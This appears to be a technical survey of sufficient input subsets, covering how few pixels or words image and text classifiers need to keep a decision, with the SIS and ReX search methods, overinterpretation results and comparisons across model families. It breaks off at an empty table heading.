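# How many input features deep networks and language models need to keep a decision

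## What a sufficient subset is and how its size is counted

A classifier takes an input with many parts, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a review, and gives it a label. Often the label stays the same after most of those parts are removed. A sufficient subset is a group of parts that is enough to keep the label, and its size is the number of parts in it. Papers on explaining model decisions also use names such as sufficient reason, rationale and abductive explanation, and they do not all test sufficiency in the same way.

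Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied networks that classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They picked test photographs that ordinary image networks classified with at least 99% confidence, then searched each one for a small group of pixels that still produced 99% confidence in the same class with everything else blanked out. For ResNet18, a common network, the group held 2.53% of the image on average, or about 26 of 1,024 pixels. To a person, these pixels look like scattered coloured dots. When four volunteers tried to classify photographs with 5% of the pixels left, roughly twice as many, they got 19.2% right, compared with 10% expected from random guessing.

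The size of a sufficient subset matters for two reasons. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that most of the field assumes people read short explanations more easily than long ones. Also, some algorithms that search for explanations are fast only when the sufficient subset is small.

### What goes into a count

The figure of 26 pixels depends on several choices that the experimenters made before they counted anything.

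The size of a subset depends partly on what counts as a feature, the unit that the experimenter keeps or removes. Carter and colleagues treated a pixel with all its colour channels as one feature, so n, the number of features in the input, was 1,024. Had they counted the three channels separately, n would have been 3,072, and k, the number of features kept, would also have changed. In text, the unit may be a sentence, a word, or a token, which is the word or word fragment that a language model reads as one item.

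Most networks accept only complete inputs, so an experimenter who removes a feature has to put a replacement value in its place. In *What made you do this?*, which introduced the search procedure behind the ship result, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) used the feature's average value across the dataset. Random values drawn from the data changed their networks' predictions by roughly the same amount as averages did, while zeros changed them more. Language models such as BERT already have a possible replacement, a special mask token that stands for a hidden word during training.

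The size of a sufficient subset also depends on what counts as the same decision. The looser definition requires only that the model's top label not change. The stricter one requires the model's score for that label to stay at or above a confidence threshold τ. The CIFAR-10 experiment set τ at 0.99, while the 2019 paper used 0.7 for handwritten digits. For a given input, raising τ can never make the smallest sufficient subset smaller. It can also change which inputs enter the average, because those that score below τ on the full input are excluded. ResNet18 reached 99% confidence on 8,596 of the 10,000 test images, so the average of 26 pixels leaves out the other 1,404.

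### Three tests of sufficiency

Let x be the original input, S the set of kept features and z another input. The input mix(S, z) has the values of x on S and the values of z everywhere else, and D is the model's decision. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts the existing methods by the values they allow z to take.

The baseline test uses one fixed z, made up of the replacement values:

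D(mix(S, z)) = D(x)

The ship experiment used this test, with the average pixel as z and the 99% threshold as part of the decision. The test takes one run of the model, and its result holds only for that z.

The probabilistic test draws z at random from a chosen distribution and asks how often the decision stays the same:

Pr[ D(z) = D(x), given that z agrees with x on S ] ≥ δ

δ is the required share, for instance 95%, whereas τ concerns the model's score on a single input. Bassan, Eliav and Gur write the required share as 1 − δ, so a smaller δ in their paper is a stricter requirement. If the features are independent, the condition means filling in the missing ones at random. If they are correlated, the kept features affect which fillings are likely.

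The region test allows no exceptions within a stated region R:

D(mix(S, z)) = D(x) for every z in R

R may contain every possible input, or only those within a small distance ε of x. Infinitely many inputs cannot be checked one by one, but bounds on the network's output can cover them all. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* takes a toy network with the input (0, 1, 1) as an example. It holds the second and third features at 1, lets the first vary between 0 and 1, and computes the lowest and highest possible values layer by layer. The predicted class scores between 46 and 55, and its rival scores between 15 and 22. Because these ranges do not overlap, the two fixed features are sufficient for every value of the first.

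The probabilistic test becomes the region test when the probability threshold δ is 1. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) treats abductive explanations, which have to hold for all values of the remaining features, as this special case.

### An example with eight features

A made-up model with eight yes-or-no features shows how the tests can disagree about a single input. The model outputs 1 when x1 = 1, with two exceptions. It outputs 0 if x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, or if x4 = 0 and x5, x6, x7 and x8 all equal 1. The input is all ones, so neither exception applies and the output is 1.

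In the baseline test with a replacement value of zero, keeping only x1 gives the model a one followed by seven zeros. Each exception requires at least one other feature to equal 1, so none applies and the output is still 1. If nothing is kept, x1 is also 0 and the output is 0, so the smallest baseline-sufficient subset is {x1}.

Under a probabilistic definition, the missing features are filled with coin flips, and the output must stay the same at least 95% of the time. With only x1 kept, the exception involving x2 and x3 has probability 1/4, and the one involving x4 to x8 has probability 1/32. The output stays at 1 with probability 3/4 × 31/32, about 73%, which is below the threshold. Keeping x2 as well rules out the more common exception and raises the probability to 31/32, or 96.9%. No other pair reaches 95%, so the smallest probabilistically sufficient subset is {x1, x2}.

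Keeping only x1 and x2 still lets one in 32 fillings of the other features change the decision, so {x1, x2} fails a region test, which requires the decision to hold for all values. Keeping x4 as well preserves the decision for every filling, which makes {x1, x2, x4} the smallest region-sufficient subset.

| Features kept | Output with zeros elsewhere | Share of random fillings that give 1 | Holds for all values? |
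|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 36.3% | no |
| x1 | 1 | 72.7% | no |
| x1, x3 | 0 | 48.4% | no |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 96.9% | no |
| x1, x2, x4 | 1 | 100% | yes |

So the same model and input give a size of one, two or three. Small changes to the settings also change the size. If the required share rises from 95% to 97%, {x1, x2} fails and the probabilistic size becomes three; at 70%, {x1} is enough. If the replacement value is one instead of zero, the baseline test passes with no features kept, because the filled-in input is the same as the original. The 2019 procedure returns no subset when the replacement values alone produce the decision.

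Each of these sizes applies to a single input. A subset can also be required to fix the output for every input. In the example, that subset contains all eight features, because each one changes the output for some input. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call the two notions local and global, and they observe that a global subset that allows no exceptions often includes nearly every feature. A model can therefore need most of its features across all inputs but very few for each decision.

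When R contains every possible input, a region-sufficient subset also passes the baseline test for any replacement value and the probabilistic test for any distribution, so the region test never gives a smaller number than the other two. When R is a small neighbourhood of x, the replacement value may lie far outside it. A region-sufficient subset may then fail the baseline test, and the region test can give a smaller number than the baseline test.

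A subset of pixels that keeps the decision under one test can fail another. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, Bassan, Eliav and Gur tested the subsets that the 2019 procedure found, which averaged 2.35% of the pixels. When an automated attack searched for a harmful change of at most 0.12 per pixel in the other pixels, the decision held for 98.1% of images. It held for 90.7% when those pixels took uniformly random values, and for only 46.1% when they were set to zero. Changes as small as 0.12 leave a white stroke nearly white, whereas zeros erase it. Part of the gap may also come from the procedure, which was designed around average values and not zeros.

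The same team trained networks to output a sufficient subset along with each label, using a different test in each training run. The subsets averaged 0.65% of the pixels for the probabilistic test, 1.42% for the region test and 23.69% for the baseline test with zeros, or roughly 5, 11 and 186 pixels. Differences between the separately trained networks may have affected these sizes, but training noise is unlikely to explain a more than 30-fold gap between the smallest and largest.

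### Minimal is not minimum

All the answers in the eight-feature example were minimum subsets, the smallest that pass. Most experiments find something weaker, a minimal subset, which no longer keeps the decision if any single feature is removed.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 = 1 or if x2 through x100 all equal 1, and the input is again all ones. Under the region test over all values, {x1} is sufficient. The set of the other 99 features is also sufficient, and it is minimal because dropping any one of them allows the output to become 0. The usual greedy method goes through the features in some order and drops each one if the remaining features are still sufficient. It ends with the other 99 features if it tries x1 first, and with x1 alone if it tries x1 last.

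Gaps of this kind also appear on real data, although measuring them requires a model whose true minimum can be computed. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) measures them on neural additive models, which pass each column of a table through its own small network and add up the results. An algorithm can therefore rank the columns by how much damage a change in each could do and keep only as many of the top ones as it needs. Under a region test, the proven minimum on a breast cancer dataset averaged 4.0 columns, while greedy deletion in plain column order ended with 16.6. On FICO HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, the figures were 5.6 and 15.6.

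A better deletion order, which accounted for how sensitive the model was to each column, reduced the greedy result on the loan data to 9.5 columns. It almost closed the gap on a third dataset, CREDIT, where both methods gave 3.8 columns to one decimal, but hardly helped on the breast cancer data. There seems to be no way to know in advance how much a better order will help.

Under the region test, a sufficient subset stays sufficient when features are added. This is not true of the baseline and probabilistic tests, which creates a further problem for greedy deletion. In the table above, keeping x3 along with x1 lowers the probability from 73% to 48%, and with zeros elsewhere it flips the output. When greedy deletion goes through the eight features in order, with zeros as replacements, it has to keep x1, and it has to keep x2 because x3 is still present. It then drops x3, keeps x4 because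 x5 to x8 are still present, and drops those four. The result, {x1, x2, x4}, is three times the minimum size and is not minimal, since x2 and x4 have both become unnecessary. In the opposite order, greedy deletion arrives at {x1}.

More passes would fix that case, but not every case. For example, a model may output 1 only when x1 = x2. If the input is (1, 1) and removed features are replaced with zeros, removing either feature changes the output, but removing both restores it. The pair therefore passes the single-removal check even though the empty set is sufficient. The guarantee that Carter and colleagues proved for their 2019 procedure covers only single removals, so their search could miss a smaller sufficient subset.

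Even a cleverer search probably can't always find the minimum in a reasonable time. For networks built from ReLU units, a standard building block, Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that finding a minimum subset is NP-complete under the baseline test and, on the usual assumptions in complexity theory, harder under the other two. They also proved that, for the baseline and probabilistic tests, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a subset within a factor of nearly n of the minimum. These are worst-case results, so a heuristic may do well on ordinary networks and photographs, but unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a minimum subset for every network.

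In practice, a measured size is an upper bound on the true minimum. A search that ends with 26 pixels shows that 26 are enough, but the minimum may be smaller, perhaps 10. A small measured size is therefore good evidence that a small sufficient subset exists under the test used, while a large one is weak evidence that none exists, because the search may have got stuck before finding it.

### Size and fraction

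Papers report size as either the count k or the fraction k/n, and converting between them requires n, which is not always easy to find. The two measures can give very different impressions. On ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, Carter, Jain and colleagues found that the network Inception v3 needed 9.14% of the image on average to keep 90% confidence, between three and four times the CIFAR-10 fraction. But the ImageNet inputs have 89,401 pixels, so 9.14% is about 8,200 pixels, more than 300 times the CIFAR-10 count. The comparison is not exact because the ImageNet experiment used a lower threshold and a faster, coarser search that removed 100 pixels at a time.

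The fraction k/n shows how much of the input the model could do without, but it can shrink just because the input is longer. If ten words determine the sentiment of a review, they are 10% of a 100-word review and 1% of a 1,000-word one. The count k avoids this problem. It is also the number of features a reader has to take in, and the computation some search algorithms need grows with it. However, k depends on how finely the input is divided. Doubling the height and width of a photograph quadruples its pixels without adding anything to the scene, and k may well rise while k/n stays about the same. Reporting both k and n lets a reader distinguish a subset that is small in absolute terms from one that is small only relative to a very large input.

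## Deleting features one at a time until the decision fails

The greedy deletion in the previous section removed features in an order fixed in advance. In 2019 Carter and colleagues published a search that uses the model to choose the order. At each step it tries deleting each remaining feature, then removes the one whose deletion lowers the model's score least. They called the resulting subsets sufficient input subsets, or SIS. Newer methods still build on the idea, and Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, credit SIS with formalising explanation by sufficiency.

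The search applies the baseline test, usually replacing deleted features with average values. The score that must reach the threshold τ can be any model output, such as the probability of a class.

### The three routines

The first routine, BackSelect, ranks the features. It starts from the complete input and runs the model once for each feature, with only that feature deleted. It then permanently deletes the feature whose removal leaves the highest score, and repeats the process on the remaining features until none are left. Each deleted feature goes on top of a stack, so the features the model needed least are at the bottom and those deleted last are at the top.

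FindSIS works in the opposite direction. It starts with every feature replaced and restores features from the top of the stack until the score reaches τ. The restored features are the subset.

An input may contain several such subsets. The outer routine, SIScollection, therefore deletes each subset it finds and, while the remaining features still reach τ, runs BackSelect and FindSIS on them again. The resulting subsets share no features, and each is sufficient on its own.

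### A five-word example

Suppose a made-up model scores how favourably a beer review describes the smell, from 0 to 100, and the threshold τ is 70. The review reads "amazing lovely smell not bad". With every word replaced, the score is 20. "Amazing" adds 60 points. If it is missing, "lovely" and "smell" add 55 together but nothing separately. "Not" and "bad" add 10 together, but either one without the other subtracts 15. The full review scores 20 + 60 + 10 = 90.

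BackSelect goes through the review as follows, taking the earlier word when two deletions tie.

| Words in place | Score | Score after deleting each word in turn | Word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazing, lovely, smell, not, bad | 90 | 85, 90, 90, 65, 65 | lovely |
| amazing, smell, not, bad | 90 | 30, 90, 65, 65 | smell |
| amazing, not, bad | 90 | 30, 65, 65 | not |
| amazing, bad | 65 | 5, 80 | bad |
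| amazing | 80 | 20 | amazing |

FindSIS restores "amazing" first, which brings the score to 80, so that word alone is the first subset. The other four words still score 85, so the search starts again on them. This time it deletes "not", "bad", "lovely" and "smell" in that order. Restoring "smell" leaves the score at 20, and restoring "lovely" as well raises it to 75, so the second subset is "lovely" and "smell". The remaining words, "not bad", score only 30, so the search ends.

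In the first pass the score fell to 65, below the threshold, and then recovered to 80. A search that stopped at the first failure would have returned "amazing", "not" and "bad". That set passes the single-removal check, because deleting any one of the three words takes the score below 70, but it is three times as large as necessary. Carter and colleagues show the same problem with a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. The set left at the first failure scored 0.700, and a complete sweep found a visibly smaller set that scored 0.704. BackSelect therefore always continues until it has deleted every feature.

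The example also shows why the method deletes features instead of adding them. If a search started with no words and added the most helpful one at each step, neither "lovely" nor "smell" would produce a gain on its own. Deletion tests each word while the other is still there.

### Guarantees and cost

The first guarantee is that no feature in a subset can be dropped on its own without the score falling below τ. This holds because FindSIS stops adding features as soon as the score reaches τ, so the set before the last addition must have scored below τ. BackSelect had already picked that smaller set as the highest-scoring of all the sets with one feature deleted, so the others must score below τ too.

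The second guarantee is that replacing every feature in the collection takes the score below τ. Some of the leftover features could still reach τ on their own, since deleting features can raise a score. The paper's pseudocode returns every subset except the last one found, which would break this guarantee, and it would return nothing for an input with only one subset. This seems to be a mistake, and the supplement to the 2021 paper repeats it.

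For simple models that add up weighted features and pass the sum through an increasing function, the first subset the search finds is also the smallest that can reach τ. It consists of the features with the largest contributions.

Ranking p features takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 runs of the model, or about p²/2, and each further subset needs a new ranking. Carter and colleagues put the total number of runs at order p²k, where k is the number of subsets found (elsewhere in this report, k is the number of features in a subset). Running all the deletions of a step in parallel cuts the number of successive steps to order pk. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of 1,024 pixels, finding one subset takes about 525,000 runs, which took 30 to 60 seconds on the team's hardware.

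### Subset sizes for reviews, DNA and digits

The beer experiment used LSTM networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to predict reviewers' ratings for aroma, appearance and palate. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions of at least 0.85 counted as strongly positive and those of at most 0.45 as strongly negative. The supplement gives subset lengths as a share of the review's words.

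Carter and colleagues compared SIS with three other ways of ranking words. Integrated gradients adds up how the output responds as the input moves from a baseline to its real value. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The third method deletes each word on its own and records the drop in score. For each of these rankings, FindSIS then added words in order until the prediction reached the threshold.

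| Ranking method | Aroma: median (maximum) | Appearance: median (maximum) | Palate: median (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9% (17.3%) | 2.6% (10.6%) | 2.4% (13.7%) |
| Single-word deletion | 5.1% (18.3%) | 3.0% (14.9%) | 2.8% (11.8%) |
| LIME | 7.2% (84.0%) | 3.7% (98.2%) | 3.0% (57.0%) |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% (89.7%) | 3.7% (89.3%) | 3.2% (56.1%) |

The SIS medians would equal between two and four words in a 100-word review. Many subsets were a single word. On test reviews that the network rated highly for appearance, the search returned "beautiful" alone 376 times, and on reviews with a low palate score it returned "watery" alone 302 times. Most reviews contained only one or two separate subsets.

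The medians for the other methods are not much larger, and for palate they are close, but the maximums differ more. For at least one review in each category, LIME and integrated gradients ranked some essential word so low that FindSIS had to restore more than half of the text. SIS has a built-in advantage here because it ranks words using the same scores, with the same replacement values, that decide whether a subset passes. LIME ranks words by removing them from the text rather than replacing them.

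For DNA, the team trained 422 networks, one per dataset, on proteins that bind to particular stretches of DNA. Each input was a sequence of 101 bases, and τ was the score that the top 10% of test sequences exceeded. Most sequences contained a single sufficient input subset (SIS). The paper plots the lengths of these subsets without stating an average, but the subsets that integrated gradients needed were significantly longer. Biologists already know the binding patterns of many of these proteins, and the SIS subsets matched them more closely than the subsets from any other method did.

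The paper gives no average for handwritten digits either. Bassan and colleagues ran the search on their own network and got 2.35%, which is about 18 pixels.

Carter and colleagues also compared two digit-recognition networks of similar accuracy. For a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, the pixels left after deletion formed connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while for a fully connected network they were spread over the whole digit. The pixels left for one network usually did not produce the same decision in the other.

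### Scaling the search to photographs

The same group published the final version of its overinterpretation paper in 2021. The original search would have taken about 4 billion runs of the network for one ImageNet photograph, so Carter and colleagues wrote a faster version of BackSelect called Batched Gradient SIS. It uses a single backward pass through the network to estimate how the confidence would change if each pixel began to fade towards its replacement value, rather than testing each deletion separately. It then deletes the 100 pixels that this estimate ranks as most dispensable at once, and repeats. Working through one photograph takes about 900 steps, and the team could process 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

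The estimate applies to fading each pixel slightly, but the search deletes 100 pixels completely, so it can delete the wrong ones. FindSIS also restores pixels 100 at a time and may restore more than it needs. The subsets always pass the test, because the search checks them with the network at the end, but the single-removal guarantee no longer holds and the subsets may be larger than those the original search would find.

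For CIFAR-10 the team kept the original search. At 99% confidence the three networks needed between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image on average.

| Network | Average size | Images at 99% confidence | Average size after calibration | Images at 99% after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.36% (24 pixels) | 7,829 | 2.94% (30 pixels) | 5,805 |
| ResNet18 | 2.53% (26 pixels) | 8,596 | 3.54% (36 pixels) | 5,934 |
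| VGG16 | 2.18% (22 pixels) | 9,048 | 8.26% (85 pixels) | 23 |

Calibration rescales a network's outputs so that its confidence matches how often it is right. These networks were overconfident, so reaching 99% confidence after calibration takes more pixels. The VGG16 figure after calibration is based on only 23 images, so it is weak evidence. For the other two networks, the subsets grew by a quarter to two fifths but stayed very small.

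The 9.14% average for Inception v3 on ImageNet hides a wide spread between classes, from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds.

### Controls on the CIFAR-10 result

A network might reach 99% confidence on 26 scattered pixels only because it behaves erratically on strange inputs. To test this, Carter and colleagues kept the 5% of pixels (about 51) that BackSelect ranked highest in each image and set the rest to zero, the average value after normalisation. They measured accuracy on these images and on images that kept a random 5% of pixels. They also trained new networks from scratch on each kind of image.

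| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Networks trained on full images classified the selected pixels almost as accurately as whole photographs, but did no better than guessing on random pixels. The high accuracy on selected pixels is almost guaranteed, since the search picks pixels that preserve the network's original prediction. The networks were slightly more confident on the selected 5% of pixels than on the full image, probably because BackSelect starts by deleting pixels that lower the network's confidence in the predicted class.

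People did far worse than the networks. The four volunteers labeled 19.2% of the photographs correctly with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with half. People label about 94% of the full photographs correctly.

Other networks were also much less accurate on the selected pixels. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached 25.8%, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Later studies with other search methods also found that the pixels depend on the network. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared the best ImageNet model from each of five families. The average overlap between two models' sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. Trędowicz and colleagues also report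 that different architectures often keep different regions of the same image.

### Overinterpretation and the retraining result

Carter and colleagues say that a model overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts that mean nothing to a person. They distinguish this from adversarial examples, where someone alters an image to fool a network, because the kept pixels have their original values, and from ordinary overfitting, because test accuracy stays high. They mainly blame the benchmarks, whose photographs contain patterns that predict the label without depicting the object. *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, an MIT EECS news article about the work, quotes Carter calling overinterpretation "a dataset problem".

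Their main evidence for blaming the data comes from retraining. They argue that if the selected pixels were only a quirk of one overconfident network, a new network could not learn from them and then do well on unseen test images. New networks did both, even when their architecture differed from that of the network that had selected the pixels.

Another explanation is that the positions of the kept pixels can encode the first network's prediction, because the search keeps pixels that support the predicted class in both training and test images. To measure how much such positions can reveal, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, took masks marking the pixels that an explanation method rates as important in CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet18 on the masks alone, with no pixel colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy,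 against 85% for a network that saw the full images. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that the selection can also encode the prediction in methods that train a feature selector and a classifier together.

Rong and colleagues used masks from gradient-based methods, not from SIS, so their figure does not carry over directly. Carter and colleagues did not report the obvious check, training a network on their masks alone, but their supplement contains a result that looks very much like a leak. A ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy when trained on full photographs and 94.9% when trained and tested on the 5% pixel subsets that a ResNet18 had selected. A ResNet18 dropped from 95.2% on full photographs to 92.5% on subsets selected by a ResNet20. In both cases the new network's accuracy almost exactly matched that of the network that had selected the pixels.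 The simplest explanation is that the new network learned to recover the selecting network's predictions, including the wrong ones.

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 model trained on the selected 10% of pixels ranked the right label first for 71.4% of images, compared with 64.5% for a model trained on a random 10%. The right label was among the top five guesses for 83.7% of images with the selected pixels and 85.4% with the random ones. Since a random 10% of pixels is enough for most of the accuracy, most of it doesn't depend on special patterns.

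The retraining result shows that the selected pixels, together with their positions, form patterns consistent enough within each class for a new network to learn them and apply them to new photographs. Random noise in the first network's outputs could not produce such patterns. The result does not show that the patterns exist in the benchmark independently of the network that selected them, or that a network trained on full images learns the same ones. The ResNet18s trained on selected pixels classified only 20.9% of full test images correctly, though the team points out that full images look nothing like their training images.

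Deletion experiments in general face a trade-off, according to *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). Without retraining, the network must classify images unlike those it was trained on, and with retraining, the pattern of deletions may reveal the label. What the retrained networks learned does not affect the sizes found for the original networks, and about 26 pixels were enough for the original ResNet18 under the baseline test.

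### Where the pixels lie

The overinterpretation argument also rests on where the selected pixels were. On ImageNet, they were concentrated along the borders of the photographs, away from the main object. For a traffic light they were in the sky, and for a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues concluded that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds.

However, the location of the chosen pixels depends on the search. On CIFAR-10, Batched Gradient SIS, deleting one pixel at a time, also chose pixels near the edges for ResNet18, while the original search did not. The team attributes the difference to the many equally valid subsets in each image. For ResNet20, the original search chose a cluster of pixels along the bottom edge because of how it broke ties. When the team broke ties at random, the chosen pixels moved towards the centre.

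Different searches find different sufficient subsets of pixels for the same network, so finding one doesn't show which pixels the network relies on when given the whole image. The border pattern on ImageNet may be due as much to the gradient shortcut as to Inception v3.

A mostly blank image may also be an unfair test. Bassan and colleagues argue that such images are far from anything in the training data and can make a subset of features look sufficient when it is not. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacked-out pixels push predictions towards unrelated classes, a problem the next section covers.

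### Ensembles, input dropout and wrong predictions

Carter and colleagues found two changes that made the subsets larger. The first was averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s reached 96.1% accuracy, against 95.2% for one, and needed more pixels to keep its decision than any of the five did alone. A subset that works for one network rarely works for another, so a subset for the ensemble has to work for several networks at once.

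The second change was input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary test images by about one percentage point but raised its accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%. The subsets grew here too, but the paper plots the growth for both changes without giving numbers.

The team takes larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people did better when they saw more pixels. That evidence is fairly weak, since the volunteers saw larger and larger parts of the same images and nobody tested whether they found an ensemble's subsets easier to recognise than a single network's. Lower confidence may also explain some of the growth. Calibration alone enlarged ResNet18's subsets from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image without changing which class it predicts, and an ensemble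 that is less overconfident than its members would also need more pixels to reach 99% confidence.

In the 2021 paper, the pixel subsets were smaller on average for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, for all three CIFAR-10 networks and at every confidence threshold tested. The same held for corrupted images. The networks were less confident about the images they got wrong, so they would normally need more pixels to reach the threshold. Carter and colleagues took this as evidence that relying on a few meaningless pixels leads to errors on real photographs.

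Kelly and colleagues found the opposite. For each of the 15 ImageNet models they tested, the average subset was larger when the prediction was wrong. After they allowed for differences in accuracy between models, subsets for wrong predictions were larger by 2.6% of the image. They used another search, ReX, which scores pixels by their estimated contribution to the classification, then adds them to a blank image until the original label returns.

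The two groups used different datasets, networks and searches, so it is hard to say which difference matters. The confidence threshold is a plausible candidate. Carter and colleagues could include a mistake only if the network had made it with high confidence, while ReX requires only that the network give the same label, so Kelly and colleagues also counted low-confidence mistakes.

Inception v3 is the only model that both groups measured, and the results show how much the size of the subset can depend on the method. Kelly and colleagues report an average of 23.9% of the image, more than twice the 9.14% from Batched Gradient SIS, even though they required only the same label and not 90% confidence. Part of the gap is probably due to their random sample of images, which included photographs that Inception v3 classified with little confidence. The 2021 experiment left those out.

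## How pixel counts vary with the model and with what replaces the removed pixels

ReX, the tool that gave 23.9% for Inception v3, searches without access to the network's gradients or other internal information. It applies the baseline test with zeros as replacement values and tests whole rectangles of the image, whereas BackSelect tests single pixels. ReX inserts the zeros after the usual preprocessing, so they normally represent a colour near the dataset average rather than black.

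### How ReX ranks and restores pixels

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, which cuts the image into four rectangles at random and runs the network on every combination of them, with the other rectangles blanked out. One of the 15 combinations is the whole image, so 14 runs are enough.

ReX then gives each rectangle a score called its causal responsibility. It looks for the smallest group of rectangles that includes this one, is enough to keep the label and has no unnecessary member. If the group has m members, the score is 1/m. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), five parts are needed together, so each scores 1/5. A rectangle that belongs to no such group scores 0, and ReX drops it.

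ReX again divides each rectangle in the smallest successful combination into four and repeats the test on the pieces. If keeping the label requires two rectangles together, ReX divides one while leaving the other intact, then does the reverse. It stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces have the same score.

The scores depend on where the cuts fall, so ReX spreads each piece's score evenly over its pixels and averages the results over 20 random partitions. For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one round gave a crude map. Further rounds showed two separate peaks, one on each side of the person, and the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus".

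Finally, ReX blanks the whole image and restores pixels from the top of the ranking until the original label returns. The result always passes the test, but it may not be minimal, because ReX never checks whether it could drop a pixel it restored early. Skipping that check keeps the number of runs proportional to the number of pixels rather than to its square. One photograph took about six seconds on the team's hardware.

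Chockler and colleagues also applied the same final step to rankings from other explanation methods. For the network ResNet50 on ImageNet, ReX's ranking needed 3.3% of the image on average. Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, needed 4.9%, LIME 6.5%, integrated gradients 40.6% and KernelSHAP, another attribution method, 66.9%. The network, replacement value and stopping rule were the same each time, so the order in which pixels are restored can change the measured size twentyfold.

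### Fifteen ImageNet models

Kelly and colleagues ran ReX with one random seed on 15 models, three from each of five families. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, half from the validation set and half from the test set, whose labels are not public. The table gives averages for the validation half. The test-half averages differ by at most 1.3 percentage points.

| Family | Average share of the image needed | Accuracy |
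|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | Huge v1 5.0%, Huge v2 6.5%, Large 8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA (transformer) | Giant 5.4%, EVA-02 Large V1 6.6%, EVA-02 Large V2 7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | Large 9.9%, Huge V2 10.3%, Huge V1 15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet152 (convolutional) | D 13.4%, B A1 14.2%, B A2 14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception (convolutional) | V4 23.0%, V3 23.9%, Inception-ResNet V2 25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

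A transformer divides the image into patches and lets them all exchange information, while a convolutional network starts by combining information within small neighbourhoods of pixels. Pixel counts differed clearly between the families in a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by rank (p < 0.001). They also differed between models within every family except Inception, according to Friedman tests, which compare models on the same images. A smaller check on 50 photographs from another dataset, Caltech-256, also showed differences between the families.

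Even the smallest fractions contain many pixels. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) reports that ReX's average across three models and three datasets is 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to need fewer pixels, and suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting. EVA Giant, with about a billion parameters, fits the pattern, but the ViT family does not, because both Huge models need more pixels than the Large one. The ResNet results don't fit it either. Chockler and colleagues measured 3.3% for ResNet50, while the much larger ResNet152 models need about 14%. That comparison is rough because the two teams used different photographs and probably different training recipes.

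Training may matter more than the number of parameters. During pretraining, EVA and ConvNeXt V2 learned to predict hidden parts of images. That practice could help them keep the same label when ReX blanks most of a photograph. Kelly and colleagues did not test this, and their 15 models also differ in input resolution and pretraining data.

### Patches and a confidence cut-off

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) reduced the computation needed for the search by dividing each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of 49 patches. It used beam search, which repeatedly extends a few promising sets by one patch each and keeps the best results. A set passes when the network's confidence reaches 90% of its confidence on the full photograph. For a VGG network, about 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs had a passing set of 10 patches or fewer, about a fifth of the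 image. Two heatmap methods found such a set for only about 50% of the photographs.

Many photographs had more than one such set. The widest beam search found an average of 1.9 sets per photograph when no two could share a patch, and 4.5 when they could share one. The team displays the sets in a structured attention graph. Each sufficient set is at the top of a tree, with the sets left after removing one patch at a time below it, each labelled with the network's confidence. In a study, 60 students judged which of two partly hidden photographs the network would score higher. Students who saw the graph got an average of 8.6 of 10 questions right, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for the two groups who saw heatmaps.

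In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) applied the same search to 13 models and 5,000 photographs, filling in the removed patches from a heavily blurred copy of the image. They also counted how many smaller subsets of each sufficient set kept at least half of the model's original confidence.

| Models | Average size in patches, out of 49 | Smaller subsets that keep half the confidence |
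|---|---|---|
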